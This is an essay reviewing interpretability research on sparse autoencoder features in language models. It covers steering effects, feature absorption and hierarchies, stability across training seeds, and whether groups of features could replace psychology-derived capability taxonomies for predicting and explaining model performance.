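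One feature in a Gemma model was labeled as representing comparisons with humans and disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to personal questions contained a disclaimer. Moderate steering against the feature's direction reduced this to 61%, as expected from the label. But it also increased the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, which would not be expected from the label. The text was about as varied as normal, so this change was not a sign of the model breaking down.

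The result was less clear in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Strengthening a disclaimer feature replaced many disclaimers with musings about the nature of thought, but 84 of 96 answers were heavily repetitive, compared with 7 of 96 before. A search of the 50 highest-ranked features in that model found no other coherent change of this kind. The Gemma feature shows that a label can be incomplete, but not how common this is. Steering can also push a model into states it never reaches by itself, since a feature's activity cannot go below zero without steering.

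Three Qwen features had labels for the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at a moderate strength left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but when all three were suppressed, the model sometimes kept the recipe layout and filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers to a mix of questions, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched to the first in strength, never produced it in 360 answers.

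A group of features can therefore have an effect that none of its members has alone, which is a reason to study groups. It is also a reason to distrust group names made by summarising the members' labels, since none of these three labels relates to soup.

### Hierarchies

An ontology needs relations as well as groups. Splitting seems to provide one, since the narrower features could be listed under the broader one, much like *is-a* in the Cognitive Atlas. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out requirements for such a hierarchy and tested SAEs trained on images. A child feature should have a more specific meaning than its parent, and children of the same parent should have similar meanings. The activity of parent and child should also be related. If "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, usually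 at least as strongly, and their activity should tend to rise together.

Grandien and colleagues measure the main requirement by taking the inputs where a child is active and calculating the share where the parent is active too. This share should be 1, but in the simulation of absorption it is 0. They also describe a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. They conclude that SAE features are a reasonable starting point for a hierarchy, but that both forms of absorption consistently damage it, even though some of the methods they tested were designed to impose structure.

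Their results come from images, but the same problem probably affects language models, where absorption is widespread. Their parent-child links are also looser than *is-a* links, since "racket" can fall under "tennis" even though a racket is not a kind of tennis. Someone building an ontology would still have to sort the links into kinds and parts by hand.

### Cutting up a continuous quantity

A hierarchy also doesn't suit concepts such as the days of the week, which language models represent as a cycle and SAEs split into separate features. The cycle affects a model's predictions. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved a model's activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the predicted words also changed gradually.

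A list of separate features leaves out the order and the distances. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. If the days are written as seven on-off features, every pair is 1.41 apart. The SAE as a whole still preserves the shape, because its features add up to roughly the original activation. But a taxonomy that lists "Monday" and "Tuesday" as separate entries doesn't record that Tuesday follows Monday.

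This may also explain some of the instability. One SAE might divide temperatures at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and another at 5, 15 and 25. Few of their features would match, although both sets would cover the same range equally well. If this is right, the features divide a real range at arbitrary points, and the group that covers the whole range should be more stable than any single feature in it.

### Are groups more stable than features?

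Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They created 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane, and trained several SAEs on mixtures of them. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, but the planes these features spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same part of the activation space.

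However, that part of the space is large, with an effective number of dimensions about 59 to 65% of the layer's total, so it could hold many unrelated concepts. The finding suggests that the unstable features are not just noise, but it doesn't show that a particular group, such as a parcel for arithmetic, would reappear if the SAEs were retrained. Sun and colleagues' stability test varied the clustering settings but kept the same SAEs. A direct test would be to train several SAEs with different seeds, cluster each one separately, and check whether the groups are active on the same sentences.

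There is better evidence that a different SAE design can make single features more stable, although the newer designs are not the most stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Recur in almost no runs | Recur in nearly every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty (older) | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
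| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The older design is the most stable but reproduces the activations less accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, is as accurate as TopK here and has about a third as many unstable features. The researchers also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary SAE. These improvements make the features depend less on the seed, but the size of the SAE is still arbitrary, and a feature that recurs in every run can still have the wrong name.

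There has been less testing of whether the same groups recur across different models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that identifies corresponding features in language models with different architectures. NeuroCogMap also matched parcels across three models, though mainly by their descriptions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found partial agreement when they asked three models open-ended personal questions. Each model kept returning to a narrow set of themes, and suppressing a single feature in each greatly reduced this repetition. But the themes were philosophy of mind in Qwen, AI disclaimers in Gemma and popular science in Llama. The three features play a similar role, but a method that matched them by their text would probably not detect this similarity.

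Features that closely match in direction don't necessarily have the same effect on a model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing matched features from two SAEs of a vision model changed the output in the same way. A larger share of pairs passed in a later layer than in an earlier one. Whether matched features also keep their names is still an open question.

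### What full access to a model can settle

Researchers can record every unit of a language model, change any activation and repeat an experiment exactly. Volunteers in a scanner tire and remember earlier trials, so if two sessions produce different groups, the change could come from the volunteers or the analysis. A model's activations are the same each time the experiment is repeated, so any difference in the groups must come from the analysis.

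Researchers can also test these methods on a language model that has learned nothing, a control with no equivalent in people. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose parameters were still random. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, so high scores alone don't show that the features reflect anything the model learned. But few of the features recurred from run to run.

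This access makes it fairly easy to check whether a result depends on the seed, and to refute a bad label by writing new text or changing a feature. It also means that separating a capability from the wording that usually goes with it takes little work once someone has thought of the alternative explanation. It doesn't determine how finely to divide the features, because two SAEs of different sizes can both describe the same perfect recordings well. Perfect recordings didn't reveal the organisation of Jonas and Kording's chip either.

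Absorption is harder to identify in features for planning or deduction than in features for spelling. Chanin and colleagues could show that a feature was wrongly inactive on "short" because anyone can check which words begin with S. Nobody has a complete list of the sentences on which a planning or deduction feature should be active, so a researcher can record exactly where a supposed planning feature is inactive and still not know which of those cases are mistakes.

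## Could groups of features replace human task labels?

Researchers already use lists of capabilities, mostly adapted from human psychology, to describe what a language model can do and to predict how it will do on new tasks. They would have little reason to switch to groups of features unless those groups did one of these jobs better. The groups would also have to work better than grouping tests by the scores that different models get on them, which is simpler and requires no data from inside the models.

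### Lists borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten domains of ability, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by applying factor analysis to people's test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

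Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten domains from the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started from 16 broad human abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones. They also split long-term storage and retrieval, which the original table treats as one ability, into two domains. If they had kept it as one, scored it as the average of GPT-5's two scores, and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's total would have been 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory leaves such decisions open, so whoever applies it to machines still has to adapt the tests, weight the domains and decide what kind of memory a model may use.

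Another problem is that the human abilities are derived from differences between people. The same tests may not group together in language models, which learn in a very different way.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also start from psychology, but they rate individual questions. Each of their 18 rubrics scores one kind of demand that a question makes, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Eleven rubrics cover abilities, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

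The two lists draw on the same psychology but differ on whether working memory belongs on a list for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues make working memory and speed separate domains, while Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems".

Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then trained a simple classifier for each of 15 language models to predict, from a question's 19 ratings, whether the model would answer it correctly. The table gives the average AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

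| Information used for prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings did best on unfamiliar material, where a list of capabilities should be most useful. These figures are a reasonable standard for groups of features to beat. *Nature* later published the study, according to Microsoft's project summary, *ADeLe*.

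The predictions are weaker evidence that the eleven abilities are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues expect the ratings for unusualness, volume and guessing to account for an important part of the predictions, and none of these is an ability. They also found that six of the ratings predicted success nearly as well as all 19, so prediction alone can't show which list divides capabilities correctly.

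### Factors computed from scores

Researchers can group benchmarks by how their scores correlate across models, instead of starting from a list. To do this, they apply factor analysis to a table of scores with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, as an example, but object that such factors are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which models and benchmarks the researchers include.

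Suppose a small language model scores 40% on arithmetic and 50% on grammar, a medium one 60% and 70%, and a large one 80% and 90%. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so factor analysis yields a single factor. But the models might do arithmetic and grammar with separate components that both improve with size. A researcher would need a model that is good at one and bad at the other to separate the two abilities using scores alone.

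With internal data, one model is enough to test whether two abilities are separate, because a researcher can suppress some of its features and see whether arithmetic gets worse while grammar doesn't. Internal data might also help with new tasks. Researchers normally need several models' scores on a new benchmark to work out how it relates to existing factors, but they could record which features are active on a new question before any model has answered it.

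### Where human labels enter

A taxonomy of features could therefore improve on both alternatives, but only if it doesn't bring the human labels back in. They can enter at six points:

1. Researchers choose the texts. If they use datasets designed to test reasoning, features for reasoning datasets are likely to form a group.
2. They choose the units, such as features, sentences or brain structures.
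3. They choose the number of groups, sometimes according to how sensible the descriptions of the groups sound.
4. They, or a language model trained on human writing, name the groups.
5. They link the groups to capabilities that people have already named.
6. They test the result, often on benchmarks sorted by those same capabilities.

Even when features are learned without labels, labels used afterward can determine which categories are found. In one baseline in *TaxoSAE* (2026), SAEs learned 10,000 features at each level of a known taxonomy without labels. The researchers then used labels to find the feature that best distinguished each category from the others at its level. This is a sensible way to locate known categories, but it could not have produced a different taxonomy.

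The table applies the list to Beam and colleagues' brain domains and to three studies of language models, with an extra row for the rule that forms the groups.

| | Beam and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues | Sun and colleagues (NeuroCogMap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | articles about experiments that neuroscientists designed | a general text collection | models' reasoning about exam questions | 49 datasets chosen to cover 45 capabilities |
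| Units | 118 brain structures | features, in blocks of 256 tokens | sentences | features, averaged over sentences |
| Grouping rule | similar links to 1,683 mental terms | active in the same blocks | a small SAE trained on sentence activity | similar activity in nearby layers |
| Number of groups | scores for prediction and separation, and ease of interpretation | researchers' choice | ratings of the groups' descriptions by a language model | partly such ratings |
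| Names | the term most connected to the others | based on the collection's source labels | written by a language model | written by a language model |
| Links to capabilities | the mental terms themselves | none | none beyond the names | activity, suppression and similarity of descriptions |
| Tests | predicting terms and structures in new articles | agreement with feature directions | accuracy in mathematics when steered | mainly effects on benchmark answers and matches with descriptions |

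The three studies of language models avoid human labels only in the grouping step. Beam and colleagues relied on human labels even in that step, because they grouped brain structures that had similar links to terms psychologists already use.

Li and colleagues relied on human labels least. They didn't select texts by capability, and they could compare their groups of features with feature directions without any labels. But they say nothing about how well the model performs any task. Sun and colleagues say the most about capabilities, and they used human labels at nearly every step. Some of this reliance on labels is unavoidable, since a capability involves success and someone has to decide which answers are correct.

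A bad choice of texts does more harm than a bad name for a group, which is easy to correct later because the group stays the same. If no text requires a model to keep track of who knows what, no grouping method can find the features that do this, and the result won't show that they are missing.

Grouping without labels is also useful only if it is repeatable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained the 15-feature SAE for a seven-billion-parameter model with five different seeds. On average, about 93% of the features in one run matched a feature in another, far more than in the large SAEs that Paulo and Belrose studied. But Venhoff and colleagues used the same threshold for a match as Paulo and Belrose. Features within these small SAEs often point in nearly the same direction, so even features for different kinds of sentence might have passed it. The paper would need to report the similarity of unmatched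 pairs to rule this out.

### Why a group is not yet a capability

A feature's activity shows that a model has detected something in the text, not that it can reliably perform a related task. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose label is about adjusting image contrast. The model can't process images, but the feature was active on image metadata, editing scripts and tutorials. A taxonomy that treated every feature as a capability would wrongly list photo editing as something the model can do.

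A model may also have an ability that no feature represents separately, because the work is spread over many features that do other things too. And a list based only on a model's features can't reveal abilities that the model lacks completely. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories, for example, came from a human list that included this ability. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect gaps in concepts the model doesn't represent.

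Bohacek and colleagues connect features to success by calculating a separate accuracy for each feature. It is a weighted average of the model's results on a benchmark, in which questions that activate the feature more count for more:

score(feature) = Σᵢ (result on question i × activity on question i) / Σᵢ (activity on question i)

Suppose a feature has an activity of 4 on a question the model gets wrong, 1 on a question it gets right, and 0 on another it gets right. The model's overall accuracy is 67%, but the feature's score, which weights each answer by the feature's activity, is (0 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 5, or 20%. The overall accuracy doesn't show that the model does badly on the kind of question that activates the feature.

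They averaged these scores over ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and bias. One of the highest-scoring features in Llama was for looping through sequences in program code. Features for checking palindromes and for the addition sign in calculations were among the lowest. They also measured how often the benchmarks activate each feature. Features for discussions of English football were among the most active, while 314 features, about 1%, were hardly active. Several of these concern an assistant explaining its own limits. Measuring activation seems promising because test designers can use it to find what their benchmarks leave out without assuming that the features are capabilities.

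The scores are harder to interpret. Bohacek and colleagues note that a feature may score badly just because it is active on the hardest questions. They relate the low score of one feature, whose label is about politely refusing inappropriate requests, to models' tendency to be too agreeable. But the score measures how often the model was right on questions that activated the feature, and the ten benchmarks mostly don't test whether a model refuses requests well.

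The researchers checked the method by removing the 100 questions most closely associated with the highest-scoring features, and the median score fell by 0.6%. Removing the 100 most closely associated with the lowest-scoring features raised it by 1.3%. This is weak support for the method because the scores are averages of the model's results, so removing questions it answered well would tend to lower them whatever the features represent.

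More surprisingly, they got broadly similar themes when they replaced Llama's features with those of another model, Gemma 2 2B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. The result also suggests that much of the pattern comes from the content of the questions, since Gemma's features can't show how Llama works internally. If so, sorting the questions by subject might work almost as well.

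### Predicting success on new tasks

Bohacek and colleagues' scores describe benchmarks that a model has already taken. A stricter test would use groups of features to predict success on benchmarks that weren't used to form those groups. Researchers could fix the groups, record their activity as a model reads each new question, and predict whether it will answer correctly. They could then compare these predictions with those from Zhou and colleagues' 19 ratings. To compare them with predictions from score factors, researchers would have to include some other models' results on the new benchmark and see how many results the factors need to predict as well as the features.

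Groups of features could do better in this comparison without dividing a model's capabilities into kinds. A model may have features that are active whenever it is uncertain, and these would predict failure in both algebra and history. They would still be useful for deciding when to trust an answer. Zhou and colleagues' ratings have a similar weakness, since a question's length can predict failure too. To show that the grouping matters, researchers would need to compare the groups with the same number of random groups made from the same features. They could also check whether different groups predict success on different tasks.

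### Selective damage

Suppressing a group of features gives more direct evidence about what it does. If two groups correspond to different capabilities, suppressing one should worsen performance on some tasks but not others, and suppressing the other should do the reverse.

Suppose a model scores 80% on each of two families of tasks, and people would say the first requires planning and the second requires recall. A researcher clusters the model's features without labels and finds groups A and B. The researcher also makes two groups from the features most active on standard planning and recall datasets. These invented results show the model's accuracy after the researcher suppresses each group.

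| Group suppressed | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A | 50% | 78% |
| B | 79% | 52% |
| "Planning" features | 63% | 65% |
| "Recall" features | 63% | 65% |

Removing group A lowers the model's score by 30 points on the first family and 2 on the second, while removing group B lowers it by 1 and 28. Adding the large losses and subtracting the small ones gives (30 + 28) − (2 + 1), or 55 points of selective damage. Removing the "planning" features lowers the score by 17 points on the family that supposedly needs planning and 15 on the other. Removing the "recall" features lowers it by the same amounts on the same families, so the selective damage for this pair is (17 + 15) − (15 + 17), or 0.

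The labelled groups have as much overall effect as groups A and B, but they don't distinguish between the families. Each accounts for a total loss of 32 points across the two families, the same as group A and slightly more than group B. With 500 questions in each family, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so noise could explain losses of 1 or 2 points but not losses of 28 or 30.

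For these tasks, A and B would be better guides than "planning" and "recall" to which abilities fail together. If both families need both planning and recall, the labels might be accurate, but they still wouldn't explain why the model can lose one family and keep the other. A better defence of the labels is that the researcher chose poor features to represent them, a problem that also affected the comparison with RDoC. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to put as much effort into choosing the labelled groups as into forming A and B.

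The researcher would also need to suppress random groups of features that disturb the model by the same amount, to measure how much of the damage is general. They would have to choose the groups being tested before seeing results on these tasks.

Even then, selective damage wouldn't show what A and B do, just as it didn't show what the "Donkey Kong transistors" did in Jonas and Kording's chip. Group A might only be needed for a format that the first family's tasks share, so the researcher would also have to rewrite each family's tasks in the other's format and repeat the test.

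### Damaging a model one human ability at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) ran part of this experiment in *Benchmark Profiling*, but only for human labels. They chose ten abilities inspired by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten specialists looked at a sample of the questions and picked the intended ability 92% of the time. This shows that the questions fit the labels, but not that a language model has a separate mechanism for each ability.

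To find the parameters that matter for an ability, they multiplied each parameter by its gradient on that ability's questions and took the absolute value. This estimates how much the error would change if they set the parameter to zero. They then zeroed the top 1.024% of the parameters in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks. Their measure of a benchmark's dependence on an ability is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it loses:

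impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

They conclude that most benchmarks need several abilities and that names such as "maths" or "logic" describe these benchmarks poorly. For instance, LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on the parameters for reasoning about time and everyday causes than on those for deduction, and the word problems in GSM8K depended only moderately on quantitative reasoning.

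Another explanation is that the parameters were not specific to the abilities. Kim and colleagues report these exact scores for a version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Parameters zeroed | GSM8K (mathematics) | NQ-Open (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Contextual recall | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 13.6% |

Guessing scores 0 on both benchmarks, so zeroing the "quantitative reasoning" parameters removed 4% of the model's mathematics score and 24% of its score on factual questions. Zeroing the "contextual recall" parameters removed 5% and 33%. Both sets reduced the factual score much more than the mathematics score, much as the labelled groups in the invented example harmed both families in the same way. Perhaps losing any 1% of these parameters harms memory for facts more than arithmetic. Zeroing the same number of random parameters would test this,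 but the main results don't include that comparison.

Kim and colleagues also report that three models have similar patterns of dependence. The average similarity between models was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they compare with a reference line at 0.5. But the average similarity between unrelated patterns can be well above 0.5. If the ten values for each model were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be about 0.85. The true figure for unrelated patterns depends on how uneven the values are, so 0.64 is not evidence that the models agree.

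This study would be fairly easy to extend into a direct comparison between label-free groups and human abilities. Michaud and colleagues grouped a model's predictions by their gradients without using labels, and Kim and colleagues select parameters using the same kind of gradient. Researchers could form ten groups of predictions by Michaud and colleagues' method, zero the parameters that matter most to each group, and compare the damage with that from zeroing the parameters selected for the ten human abilities. If the damage on new benchmarks were more selective for the label-free groups, that would be good evidence that they describe the model better.

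### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the evidence about internal groups comes from small models. Li and colleagues used one model with two billion parameters, Bohacek and colleagues used five with two to eight billion, and Kim and colleagues used three with seven or eight billion. The largest model had nine billion parameters in Sun and colleagues' study and 32 billion in Venhoff and colleagues'. Larger models may divide their work differently, so the results of testing groups in an eight-billion-parameter model might not hold in a larger one.

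Methods that need only a model's answers are easier to apply to larger models. Zhou and colleagues' 15 models included one with 405 billion parameters and OpenAI's o1, whose activations outsiders can't record. But their ratings were much less accurate for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.710. They attribute such drops partly to having too few questions that challenge the best models. Groups of features would therefore have more room to improve on human labels in a model like o1, but only OpenAI could test this.
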